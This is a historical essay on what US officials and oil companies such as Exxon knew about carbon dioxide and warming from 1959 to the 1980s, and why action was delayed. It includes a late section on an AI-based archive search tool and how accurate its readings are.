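Heffner (1970), the deputy director of the White House science office, replied four months later that he had found "two classes of doom-sayers", those who expected dust in the air to bring on an ice age and those who expected carbon dioxide to raise the oceans. He made fun of both but dismissed neither, writing that the possible consequences were so large that it was important to find out the truth. He was asking the head of the federal weather agency to give the problem some attention, and he planned to use it as an example in a speech to engineers. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes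 declassified files, found no record of whether he followed up on either, according to its commentary as reposted by ohomen171 (2024) in *Even In The Days Of President Nixon There Was Awareness Of Global Warming*.

Heffner had some reason to be unsure, since temperatures had been falling. But two opposite warnings should not have reassured anyone, because either warming or cooling would have been harmful. Heffner recognised this when he asked for an investigation.

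In December 1971 his office drew up a plan for one. Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers’ Climate Research Plan* describes six global and ten regional stations that would measure carbon dioxide, sunlight and particles in the air. Five agencies would have run the programme for six years, at a cost of up to $23 million a year. The planners wrote that no cost-benefit analysis was feasible. They called the benefits immense but impossible to quantify, because the research would help to ensure "man's survival".

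The government never carried out the plan, and the Archive found no document explaining why. In 1973 the government opened a much smaller network of carbon dioxide stations in Alaska, American Samoa and Antarctica. Early that year Edward David, the head of the science office, quit in frustration, and Nixon abolished the office. These events may explain why the plan wasn't carried out, but nobody has shown that they do.

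The problem was well known in Washington by then. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, which the historian Naomi Oreskes co-wrote, traces discussions of it among scientists, agency heads, White House staff and members of Congress, including Senator Edmund Muskie, an architect of the act. The paper disputes a Supreme Court statement that the study of climate change was in its infancy in 1970, so its argument is legal as well as historical. The memos support its basic claim that people close to the president knew about the risk.

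### Press's memo and Schlesinger's note

On 7 July 1977, President Jimmy Carter received a more careful warning than Moynihan's. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, told him in *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977) that carbon dioxide was 12% above its pre-industrial level and might reach 1.5 to 2 times that level within sixty years. The resulting warming could be from 0.5 to 5°C.

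Press also explained why the problem was urgent even though the harm was distant. The effects would become evident not long after 2000, but countries could not switch quickly to other sources of energy. By the time alternatives were ready, the situation might be out of control. Carbon dioxide would also take about a thousand years to clear, even after fuel burning fell sharply.

Press advised President Carter that emergency limits on fossil fuel were not justified in the near term. But he recommended that Carter take carbon dioxide into account in his long-term energy strategy, which meant saving energy, preparing to use more nuclear power and funding research on solar and other renewable energy. Press offered to work with other agencies on alternative research plans if Carter agreed.

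James Schlesinger, who was about to become the first secretary of energy, attached a note saying he thought the policy implications were "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement and policy initiatives", as quoted by Portside. This would have been a good objection to emergency limits, but Press had already ruled those out. It did not address Press's argument for including carbon dioxide in long-term planning, which depended on how long it takes to replace an energy system. A president could be unsure whether warming would be 0.5 or 5°C and still want solar research to start early.

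Portside infers that Carter followed Schlesinger's advice. CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022) quotes Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's chief domestic policy adviser, who gave a different explanation. He recalled that the administration promoted conservation while also encouraging domestic oil and gas, because dependence on foreign oil seemed dangerous after the 1973 oil crisis. He was speaking more than forty years later, but Carter's energy programme fits his account.

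Later that month the National Academy of Sciences published *Energy and Climate*, a study chaired by Revelle. Its opening chapter, *Overview and Recommendations*, warned that it could take decades to find ways to estimate the climatic changes reliably. In 1965, Revelle's panel had hoped for useful predictions within two or three years. Officials waiting for better forecasts in 1977 had therefore been told that the wait could last about as long as an energy transition.

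### The Charney report

Two groups tried to narrow the range in 1979. One was JASON, a group of physicists who usually advised the government on defence. According to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), JASON estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 to 3°C, with about 10°C at the poles and 0.7°C at the equator. But its members wrote that, because the uncertainties were so great, it was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions".

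Climate scientists were unimpressed by what they called JASON's "little physics project". They felt that climate was their territory and that the model was too simple. Their objections, like Simpson's criticism of Callendar, combined professional pride with a fair technical point.

JASON's lead author, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, briefed many policymakers. *A Personal Perspective on the Public Policy Implications of the Charney Report*, a participant's account, credits those briefings with helping to bring about the Academy's own studies. MacDonald also argued in the *Washington Post* against subsidising synthetic fuel (liquid fuel and gas made from coal and shale) because it would release more carbon dioxide than the existing mix of fuels. Senator Abraham Ribicoff read the article and asked the Academy for guidance.

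The Academy gathered nine scientists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days in July 1979, under the meteorologist Jule Charney. They examined the most advanced computer models of the atmosphere, which projected 2 to 3.5°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. They also looked for any process that could cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found none strong enough. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, put the most probable warming near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

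The range was still wide, but its low end had risen. Press's low estimate of half a degree might have been tolerable. Charney's group found no realistic model in which doubling carbon dioxide produced negligible warming, and said they had tried to find a reason to expect so little and failed. Those who wanted to wait could still cite uncertainty about how much the world would warm, but it was now much harder to argue that it might hardly warm at all.

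They also thought that scientists had seriously underestimated how much heat the deeper ocean could absorb, which might delay the warming by several decades. Such a delay gives people more time before the damage, but it also hides damage that is already on the way. If the sea delays half of the warming, a government that has measured 0.5°C has another 0.5°C still to come. Charney and colleagues wrote that people might therefore get no warning until an appreciable change was inevitable.

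Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, put this more bluntly in the foreword, in the report's best-known sentence: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The nine scientists themselves made no recommendation about fuel. Their task was to assess the climate, and they did not think they were competent to forecast what society would do.

Nierenberg and colleagues describe a meeting in October 1979, chaired by Suomi, at which board members complained of "hurried and irregular procedures" and objected that readers had taken the report for the board's official position. The members wanted a slower and broader study.

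### The government orders a study and subsidises coal

In the month Charney's group met, Carter proposed an $88 billion plan to make synthetic fuel from coal and shale. The Energy Security Act, which became law in June 1980, set up a corporation to encourage production of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. It also required the Academy to spend three years studying the effects of carbon dioxide from that fuel and other sources.

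The government was therefore paying to increase emissions in 1980, so its choice was not simply between cutting them and leaving things as they were. When an official called the programme's contribution, about 1% of global emissions in 1990, insignificant, the ecologist George Woodwell objected that there was little basis for making the problem worse at all. Uncertainty was a better argument against emergency limits on existing fuel than for a large new subsidy. MacDonald asked only that the government understand the long-term consequences before it committed the money.

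Other officials were thinking about oil. In September 1980 the deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an article about coal and the environment. She wrote that the administration's policy was to triple the amount of coal burned by 1995. She discussed acid rain and water quality but not carbon dioxide.

Press had changed his tone as well. In April 1980 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president, showed him a draft report on carbon dioxide. He replied angrily that it exaggerated the dangers and played down the uncertainty. He wrote that with the country in trouble over energy, inflation and foreign affairs, it was "a serious disservice to the public" to spread alarm about something so speculative. Three years earlier he had told Carter that the evidence had raised the issue "from speculation to a serious hypothesis", and Charney's group had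 strengthened that evidence since. The council revised the report and published it in January 1981, long after the synthetic fuel law had passed.

### How the question passed to economists

Congress wanted to know how warming would affect people and the economy, a question Charney's group had set aside. In October 1979 Ribicoff asked for an assessment of the economic and social effects, and Press made a similar request in January 1980. The Academy chose the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling to lead a small committee that included Revelle, Woodwell, the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky, and the physicist William Nierenberg, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography.

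In the spring of 1980 Schelling's committee reported in a letter that carbon dioxide would raise "exceedingly difficult and divisive policy questions", most of which nobody yet knew enough to answer. It concluded: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

In 1980 the evidence that scientists could learn faster than the problem grew was mixed. They had learned a good deal since 1965, and now had better models, twenty years of measurements from Mauna Loa and a clearer idea of what the oceans absorb. But the forecast of useful predictions within a few years had turned out to be too optimistic. Learning also had to finish well before the problem arrived, to leave time to make decisions and replace the power stations. The Academy had said in 1977 that moving from one major energy source to another takes several decades, and the ocean would add its own delay.

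The three-year study's committee had several of the same members, with William Nierenberg as chairman. The White House science office provided $250,000 at the start, but work largely stopped for most of a year until the office approved full funding in June 1981. Nierenberg and the committee's executive secretary, John Perry, spent the first half of 1981 lobbying for that funding, and Perry also published an editorial against complacency that year. The government closed its carbon dioxide research office in mid-1981. AIP's *climate change in the 70s* records that most of the scientists who commented on the closure thought a promising programme had ended too soon, although they disagreed about how urgent the problem was.

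In September 1981 the committee divided up the report. The economist William Nordhaus would forecast fuel use and emissions, Smagorinsky would cover the climate, and Revelle the ice sheets and the sea. Other members would cover the carbon cycle and farming. Schelling would write alone about the consequences for society. So economists wrote on the two most important policy questions, how much carbon dioxide to expect and how much the warming would matter. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, Schelling's chapter largely repeated the conclusions of his 1980 letter.

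This made the decision whether to act depend on economists. Climate scientists could establish that the world would warm by 3°C, but that was no longer enough, because someone also had to compare the damage with the cost of preventing it. A benefit that nobody could quantify, such as the one Nixon's advisers had claimed in 1971, carries little weight in such a comparison.

Congress had asked an economic question, which the physicists had said was outside their competence. The documents do not show Schelling or Nordhaus rejecting a claim because a physicist had made it, so this was not disciplinary gatekeeping of the kind Callendar faced.

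### Similar physics, different advice

The report, *Changing Climate*, came out in the autumn of 1983. It expressed deep concern but recommended no immediate change to the US energy programme. The EPA published *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* the same autumn. Its projections were more alarming, but according to Nierenberg and colleagues, it also concluded that no short-term change in energy policy was possible.

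Better evidence of danger may persuade a government that thinks limits are premature, but more alarming forecasts will not help much if it thinks limits cannot work. In that case, it needs to see an alternative to coal that it could adopt. Nierenberg and colleagues find both concerns in the assessments of the period, which stopped short of recommending major policy changes because of uncertainty and a lack of good alternatives.

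People who agreed about the physics could also disagree about when to act, because the answer depended on economic assumptions, such as the future price of energy. When fuel is expensive, people use less of it, and carbon dioxide takes longer to double. Charney and colleagues gave doubling dates for three rates of growth in fossil fuel use. The last column of the table shows when a government would have to start to complete a forty-year change of fuels before the doubling.

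| Yearly growth in fossil fuel use | Carbon dioxide doubles | Latest start for a forty-year change |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 2030 | about 1990 |
| 2% | 2045 to 2050 | 2005 to 2010 |
| none | well into the 22nd century | after 2060 |

The calculation is rough, because it ignores the emissions avoided during the change, and nothing special happens when carbon dioxide doubles. But the climate sensitivity is the same in every row. In 1983 someone who expected 4% growth had about seven years to prepare, and someone who expected 2% had more than twenty. Four per cent had been the normal rate until a few years before 1979. High oil prices gave reason to expect slower growth, but they also pushed the United States towards coal and synthetic fuel, which would have made matters worse.

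Another assumption was how well people would adapt. If farmers can change crops and cities can build sea walls cheaply, 3°C of warming costs much less than if they cannot. The abstract of JASON's report concluded that warming would "not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere", which shows that scientists were still open to the idea that it might be beneficial overall. Physical scientists also made optimistic assumptions. Revelle's 1977 study concluded that the threat of more than 6°C of warming would lead people to curb the growth of fossil fuel use long before such warming happened. That assumes people respond to a forecast, and the people who would have had to respond were the study's own readers.

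The discount rate also matters, and climate measurements cannot settle what it should be. It is the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits are reduced relative to present ones. Suppose warming will cause $100 billion of damage a century from now. Preventing it is worth about $14 billion today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only $760 million at 5%. A $5 billion programme that prevented the damage would therefore be worth funding at 2% but not at 5%.

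An adviser could accept everything in the Charney report and still recommend waiting. The assumptions behind that recommendation were harder for an outsider to check than the radiation physics. Someone who read only the advice might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that scientists doubted the warming.

### The quarrel over *Changing Climate*

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell blame William Nierenberg for the report's calm tone. They argue that in 1980 scientists were moving towards agreement on limiting carbon dioxide, and that Nierenberg rewrote the summary and conclusions to play down the physical scientists' concerns and emphasise the economists' views. They attribute this to his belief that people would easily adapt, and suggest that politics also influenced him.

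Nicolas Nierenberg replied to them in 2010 with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel. He is the chairman's son and so not a neutral judge, but their argument relies on dated letters and minutes that other historians can check.

They are convincing about how the committee came to exist. The Academy's climate board first asked William Nierenberg to lead its work on carbon dioxide in October 1979, a year before Ronald Reagan won the presidency. It formally appointed him in September 1980, when Carter was still in office and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. This timing weakens the connection Oreskes and her co-authors draw between his appointment and his conservative politics and role in Reagan's transition team. Congress had also asked for an economic assessment, and Schelling had just led one, so the inclusion of two economists on the committee is less striking than Oreskes and her co-authors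 suggest.

The 2010 paper also corrects some of the evidence about William Nierenberg's opinions. Oreskes and her co-authors wrote that he repeatedly suggested to the committee that warming was not serious, and cited a discussion of a theory about ocean circulation. According to the 2010 paper's reading of the minutes, he called that theory speculative and said that most oceanographers disagreed with it. His remark that the effect of carbon dioxide was "not particularly different" from other effects came from a memo about the difficulty of forecasting climate, not about how much harm warming would do. In his preface to *Changing Climate*, he wrote that problems of this kind "should not be avoided or ignored until the fog lifts".

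There was probably no consensus for action for him to suppress. JASON had advised against far-reaching action, Charney's group had given no advice on policy, and an international meeting at Villach, Austria, had called it premature to plan the control of carbon dioxide. Spencer Weart wrote that "nobody of consequence" proposed to regulate emissions in those years. Scientists agreed that substantial warming was likely, and some of them, like Woodwell and MacDonald, opposed the synthetic fuel programme, but there was no consensus for limiting emissions.

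Nierenberg and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion that the report expressed the view of the entire committee. They found no sign in the minutes that members had difficulty agreeing, but minutes often omit private reservations, and people sign joint reports for many reasons. Woodwell had objected to any increase in emissions only months before he sat on Schelling's 1980 committee, which concluded in its letter that there was time to learn. His membership does not prove that he thought waiting was safe. William Nierenberg also took on drafting the recommendations, which gave him more influence over them than most members had.

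Even so, the documents contain little evidence that one man changed the outcome by distorting the science. The advice to wait was already in the JASON report and Schelling's letter, and a different chairman with the same members and the same instructions from Congress would probably have produced a similar report.

### Reasons given and reasons inferred

The people who recommended waiting gave several reasons in writing. Historians, journalists and former officials have proposed other reasons, but the evidence for those is less direct.

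| Reason for delay | Who gives it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The effects are too uncertain | Schlesinger in 1977, JASON in 1979, Press in 1980 | Stated at the time |
| There is time to learn more | Schelling's committee in 1980 | Stated at the time |
| Energy, inflation and foreign affairs are more pressing | Press in 1980 | Stated at the time |
| Carter wanted more domestic oil and gas | Eizenstat, in CleanTechnica | Recalled decades later |
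| The White House feared that carbon dioxide would stall its energy bill | Nierenberg and colleagues | Inferred from the timing and from letters |
| Indifference held up money for the Academy's study | Nierenberg and colleagues | Inferred from the delay |
| The committee's chairman played down the danger | Oreskes, Conway and Shindell | Inferred, and disputed |

In writing, officials and advisers most often gave uncertainty as their reason for waiting, and they had good grounds, since Charney's highest estimate was three times his lowest. But they applied this reasoning unevenly. Press cited uncertainty in 1980 to argue against publicity about carbon dioxide, while the administration he served was committing billions of dollars to synthetic fuel, whose effect on the climate was uncertain for the same reasons. This makes Nierenberg and colleagues' inference about the energy bill plausible,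 although they quote no official who admits to it.

The problem of diffuse benefits hardly appears in these documents. Moynihan, Heffner and Press do not mention coal companies' losses, lobbying or the next election in their memos. Such concerns may not have mattered much yet, because nobody had proposed a limit that would cost a company anything. Or officials may have left them out of memos that others would read. The government's files don't show which explanation is right, but oil companies were also studying carbon dioxide by then and kept their own files.

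## What oil companies knew and what they said

The nuclear weapons physicist Edward Teller warned the American oil industry about carbon dioxide in November 1959, six years before the White House published the work of Revelle's panel. He spoke at Columbia University, where more than 300 executives, officials and academics had met to mark the industry's centenary. The historian Franta's *On its hundredth birthday in 1959, Edward Teller warned the oil industry* quotes Teller telling the audience that a 10% increase in carbon dioxide would bring enough warming to melt the icecap and submerge New York.

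When someone asked him for a summary, Teller was more careful. He said carbon dioxide was 2% above normal and might be 8% above by 1980, and that the planet would get "a little warmer", perhaps by 1 to 5°F. His carbon dioxide forecast was good, since the measured level rose by about 7% between 1957 and 1979. But he was wrong about New York. Carbon dioxide has since risen by far more than 10% without submerging the city, because ice sheets take centuries to melt. Executives had some reason to doubt the most alarming part of the speech.

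Nobody recorded how the audience reacted. Robert Dunlop, an oil company president who also spoke that day, testified to the Senate in 1967 as chairman of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. He argued that electric cars would have no real advantage for air quality, because by the time they were practical the industry would have cleaned up petrol engines. He discussed several exhaust gases but not carbon dioxide. The omission does not show whether he disbelieved Teller or had forgotten what Teller said.

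In 1968 the American Petroleum Institute's own consultants, scientists at the Stanford Research Institute, advised it that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. They wrote that significant temperature changes were "almost certain to occur by the year 2000" if fuel use kept growing, and that the damage could be severe. This forecast was more confident than anything Revelle's panel had written, though the world was cooling slightly at the time. Unlike Revelle's panel, they also recommended work on ways to control carbon dioxide emissions.

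### Exxon's research, 1977 to 1982

In July 1977, the month Frank Press wrote to President Carter, a scientist named James Black briefed Exxon's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his slides showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares that slide with a modern climate simulation.

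Exxon started its own research the next year. Garvey (2019), a chemical engineer hired for the project, told Congress that management was concerned enough to commit to "a significant research effort". The main project used a tanker to measure how quickly the oceans absorb carbon dioxide, one of the most important questions in climate science. InsideClimate News reports that Exxon budgeted more than $1 million for it over three years, while its research division spent $300 million a year, so the project received about a tenth of a percent of the research budget.

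In October 1979 Steve Knisely, a summer employee at Exxon, calculated how much the world's energy supply would have to change to keep carbon dioxide below various levels. He assumed in *Controlling the CO2 Concentration in the Atmosphere* (1979) that half of all emissions stay in the air, which meant people could burn only about a fifth of the recoverable fossil fuel before carbon dioxide doubled. With no limits, he expected 400 ppm around 2010 and a doubling around 2050. The concentration was 410 ppm in 2019, so his first date was about five years too early.

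Knisely considered 440 ppm relatively safe. He thought staying below it would be extremely difficult and costly, if it was possible at all, because the world would have to start replacing coal in the 1990s and get half its energy from non-fossil sources by 2010. At the present rate of increase, the concentration will pass 440 ppm in about 2031. He called the potential problem "great and urgent", but added that too little was known to recommend a major change in energy use. JASON had given the government similar advice that year.

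By 1982 Exxon's scientists were running their own climate models. Roger Cohen, who directed one of its laboratories, summarised the results in a letter to head office (Cohen, 1982). He wrote that the increase in carbon dioxide had not yet caused a measurable change in climate, but described a "clear scientific consensus" (quoted in Inside Climate News, *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*) that doubling its concentration would cause 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, the same figures as in the Charney report.

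In November 1982 M. B. Glaser, an Exxon environmental manager, sent managers throughout the company a briefing on the greenhouse effect. In his covering note, he told them they could use it when discussing the issue with outsiders but should not give it to anyone outside Exxon (Glaser, 1982, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*).

### Laurmann's briefing to the Institute

Other companies were following the research. Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too* records that the Institute ran a task force on carbon dioxide between 1979 and 1983, with members from nearly every major oil company. On 29 February 1980, five people from the Institute, Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio met at LaGuardia Airport in New York to hear from a consultant, the Stanford engineer John Laurmann.

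In slides attached to the American Petroleum Institute's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980), Laurmann assumed 3% growth a year and expected 1°C of warming by 2005, which would be "barely noticeable". He expected 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects". He stressed that the error in climate modelling was very large, and put the chance of reaching 2.5°C as early as 2005 at one in ten. On one slide, he predicted that 2.5°C of warming would halt world economic growth in about 2025, which was inconsistent with his 2038 date for that much warming.

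Laurmann told the task force that if new energy sources took as long to spread as theory suggested, there was "no leeway". But he also said the case for immediate action depended on whether that theory was right and on the discount rate. Growth in fossil fuel use of 2% a year or less would ease the problem considerably. Economists would soon weigh the same considerations for the National Academy of Sciences.

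In response, the task force considered studying how long a new energy source takes to spread around the world, and preparing to answer questions about carbon dioxide from synthetic fuel. The Institute put off acting on the warning, as the government was doing. The minutes record no objection to Laurmann's science and no proposal to limit emissions.

### How accurate Exxon's projections were

Supran and colleagues were the first to test Exxon's forecasts systematically. They began with 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, and kept the 12 that projected both temperatures over time and the carbon dioxide or other influences that would change them. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were papers from 1985 to 2003. Some gave separate projections for high, middle and low emissions, which brought the total to 16. The company's scientists built or ran the models for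 12 of the 16, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

To score a projection, Supran and colleagues fitted one straight line to its temperatures and another to the measured temperatures, from the year of publication to 2019 or the projection's final year, whichever came first. They counted the projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

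A forecaster who understands the climate could still fail this test by misjudging how much coal people will burn. The second test therefore compares the warming with the extra heating that caused it. For carbon dioxide, that heating is roughly

extra heating (watts per square metre) = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration).

Raising carbon dioxide from 340 ppm, its level in 1982, to 410 ppm, its level in 2019, adds 1.0 watt of heating per square meter. Doubling it adds 3.7 watts. If a model projected 0.5°C of warming from the first increase, it would imply 3.7 × 0.5, or about 1.9°C, from a doubling. This figure is lower than the climate sensitivity because the oceans delay part of the warming.

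| Test | Accurate, of 16 projections | Accurate, of 12 separate graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming per unit of extra heating | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C. Academic and government models of the period averaged 0.19°C.

The scoring rule favors forecasts with wide error bars. Only three of the 12 graphs and tables had no error bars, and the two that failed the first test were among them. The earliest projection, which Black showed to Exxon's managers in 1977, was much too warm and scored worse than a forecast of no warming. By 1982, the managers had much better forecasts.

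Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the study's grant record lists the Rockefeller Family Fund as a funder. But the company documents are public, so a critic can repeat the calculation.

Exxon's managers knew in 1982 that their own scientists agreed with outside ones, and that all of the company's projections showed warming. The high scores do not mean that the managers could have known then that the forecasts were right.

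### What the companies told the public

By 1988 Exxon was preparing to argue in public that the science was doubtful. An employee wrote in an internal memo that year that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1989 the industry launched the Global Climate Coalition, a "massive lobbying effort" according to *In Their Own Words* (2021), an interview with Franta. The George C. Marshall Institute also began publishing on warming that year, and Exxon's newsletter later cited its work against "dire predictions".

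In a 1998 plan, the Petroleum Institute defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become part of the "conventional wisdom". CIEL, a campaign group that wants courts to hold oil companies liable, quotes the Institute's own words in *Smoke and Fumes* (2017).

Exxon's executives contradicted the company's own research. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuel had caused any significant warming. Eleven company documents from 1979 to 1985 had estimated when such warming would become detectable, and the middle estimate was 2000. The IPCC had announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on the climate.

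In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 ppm would differ from those of 450 ppm, because the models were "not that good". A 1982 projection by Exxon's planners put the difference in warming at 1.3°C. The logarithmic rule with a sensitivity of 3°C gives 1.2°C. Tillerson could fairly have said that the exact figure was uncertain, but scientists did have a useful estimate.

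### The company's reply

Massachusetts is one of several states that have sued ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, for allegedly deceiving the public. *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, written by one of the company's lawyers in December 2020, lists passages that the state's attorney general left out when quoting the old memos. The table compares what each side took from five of the memos.

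| Exxon document | What Massachusetts cited | What the lawyer added | How the two fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knisely's study, 1979 | Limiting the effects would take major cuts in fossil fuel | Too little was known to recommend a change | Both are there, but the lawyer left out "great and urgent" from the sentence before |
| Henry Shaw's forecast, 1980 | A comparison with nuclear holocaust and world famine | The problem was "not as significant" as those | The lawyer is right, and the state reversed the meaning |
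| Cohen's memo, 1981 | Effects could be catastrophic for many people | Effects in 2030 would probably be "well short of catastrophic" | Cohen expected worse effects after 2030 |
| Cohen's letter, 1982 | There was a clear consensus on warming | The consensus was "not unanimous" | Most scientists can agree while a few dissent |
| Glaser's briefing, 1982 | The effects might not be reversible | Big changes in energy use would be "premature" | Glaser's briefing contains both |

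Anderson is right that the memos contain more doubt than the state's quotations suggest. He also notes that Knisely was a summer intern, although a senior colleague sent the study on and repeated its main conclusion in the covering memo. Even with the missing passages included, the memos show that Exxon's scientists mostly thought that warming was likely, that its size and timing were uncertain, and that there was time to study it. In 1984 Shaw told colleagues that society had time to adapt, and cited recent studies by the Academy and the EPA in support.

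Exxon can also point out that its scientists published some of their research in journals, and that one of the most accurate projections appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy. This is a good answer to the charge that it hid its climate science from other scientists. It does not excuse telling the public something different, because few of the people who heard Raymond or Tillerson would have read the papers.

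Uncertainty was a reasonable defence in 1982, but it weakened as the evidence grew. Exxon's scientists had expected the warming to become detectable around 2000. When it did, the company's executives kept citing uncertainty about whether people were causing it.

### When organised denial began

The government shelved the warnings between 1965 and 1983. Historians usually date organised denial, meaning campaigns to persuade the public that the danger was unproven, to 1989, which is too late to have caused those decisions. Nor did Exxon have secret figures that would have changed them, because the government had received the same estimate of warming from Charney's group in 1979. Secrecy matters more when a company knows something outsiders do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the energy industry's example to argue for independent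 checks on AI companies' safety claims.

Franta argues in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* that the industry's disinformation began earlier than is usually thought. In August 1980, six months after Laurmann's briefing, the Petroleum Institute published a booklet, *Two Energy Futures*. In it, the Institute acknowledged that some scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the world, but listed the astronomer Carl Sagan among those who were "more sanguine" because they saw a cooling effect that would counteract the warming.

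Sagan and two colleagues had actually written that clearing forests and spreading deserts make the Earth reflect more sunlight. They estimated that this might cool the planet by another 1°C by 2100, but only if people transformed nearly all of its land surface. Even then, the cooling would offset only part of the warming. The booklet also quoted the industry-supported World Coal Study's finding that knowledge of carbon dioxide did "not justify delaying the expansion of coal use". The booklet did not mention Laurmann's forecast.

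Franta discloses that he has consulted on climate lawsuits, but his evidence that the Institute misrepresented Sagan is convincing. The booklet shows that misleading public messages began at least nine years before the Global Climate Coalition. The booklet is much weaker evidence about why the government waited. Carter's synthetic fuel programme had become law two months before it came out, and Franta does not show that any official read the booklet or changed a decision because of it.

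He has better evidence that the coal study itself had influence. In 1980 its director, Carroll Wilson, lobbied Carter to have the seven largest Western economies triple their coal production. When someone told him this was unrealistic, he reportedly replied, "Doubling then!" The seven governments adopted his recommendation that year. But Wilson was offering a substitute for scarce oil to governments that already wanted one. His view that carbon dioxide was no reason to delay was also close to what JASON and Schelling's committee had told the US government.

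Company campaigns are a much better explanation for delay after 1988, when governments began to negotiate limits on emissions. Companies then had something specific to lose, as the idea of diffuse benefits predicts. The Institute's 1998 plan shows what it was trying to achieve, but not how much of the later delay the campaigns caused, because the limits would have been costly and politically difficult even without the campaigns.

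### Searching company archives with AI

Exxon's employee magazines provide another check on the dates. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes an AI tool for searching millions of pages of company documents, most of which became public through lawsuits. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, which can read only the documents a researcher selects. A search for Exxon documents containing the word "climate" found 241, with 1,547 uses of the word.

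Akselrad and Proctor asked INDRA how the meaning of the word changed, and INDRA found no magazine from 1931 to 1991 that used the word for the climate of the whole planet. In September 1992, a few months after the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the newsletter *Exxon Today* ran an article headlined "Facts Belie Greenhouse Scare". In November 1997, just before governments met in Kyoto to agree on emissions limits, Exxon told employees in the newsletter that the link between fossil fuel and warming was "only a belief". Similar articles appeared until at least 1999.

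This pattern supports the later start date for organised denial, and suggests that Exxon attacked the science when governments were close to limiting emissions. It also suggests that ordinary employees heard nothing about the subject while their managers received detailed briefings.

INDRA's word counts, which come from ordinary software, are more reliable than its interpretations of passages, which come from a language model. The software found that "anthropogenic" never appears in the archive's fossil fuel magazines. In tests, the language model invented none of 3,643 quotations and credited about 0.5% of them to the wrong document. The same kind of model without INDRA's safeguards misattributed 5 to 9%. The tests did not check whether the model interpreted the quotations correctly.

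In one session INDRA processed extracts from more than a hundred issues of Exxon's magazines and described the company's view of climate as "actively debated but taken-seriously". That would have been fair to say of Cohen's laboratory in 1982, but it was wrong about a newsletter that mocked the idea of global warming. Akselrad and Proctor call this the gullibility problem, because the model treats what companies write about themselves as true. People can make the opposite mistake and read every expression of doubt as a tactic, including doubts that Exxon's scientists shared with the Academy.

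The archive is also limited because researchers have only tens of thousands of pages of internal fossil fuel documents, many obtained by people looking for evidence against the companies. Akselrad and Proctor expect lawsuits to release millions more over the next several years. Those files could show whether companies lobbied officials about carbon dioxide before 1988 in ways nobody has yet documented.

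## How accurate the early forecasts were, for climate and for AI

Exxon's scientists forecast warming well, but they began in the late 1970s, when they had computer models and nearly twenty years of measurements from Mauna Loa. Arrhenius and Callendar had neither. A warning about something new also comes before anyone has good data, so their record is a better guide to how far people should trust it.

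A forecast can be right about some things and wrong about others, so it is best to score three parts separately: the mechanism (what causes what, and how strongly), the speed (when it will happen), and the value (whether the result will be good or bad for people). A government needs all three before it can sensibly act.

Arrhenius described the mechanism well enough that scientists still use his logarithmic rule, although his estimate of 5 to 6°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide was about twice today's best estimate. He greatly underestimated the speed of the increase. He expected a doubling to take about three thousand years, but the concentration is already 54% above its pre-industrial level. He also wrongly expected warming to be beneficial. *Which early works are cited most frequently in climate change research literature?* summarises his popular book, published in English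 in 1908, in which he concluded that people would need a warmer Earth to feed their growing numbers.

Callendar made the same three judgements in 1938, with the same pattern of success and failure. He was partly right about the benefits. Ed Hawkins, replying to a reader on his website Climate Lab Book, agrees that farmers in the far north can grow new crops and that an ice age is less likely. But Callendar either did not think of rising seas and extreme heat or did not see that they would be harmful.

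### What MIRI learned from Arrhenius and Wiener

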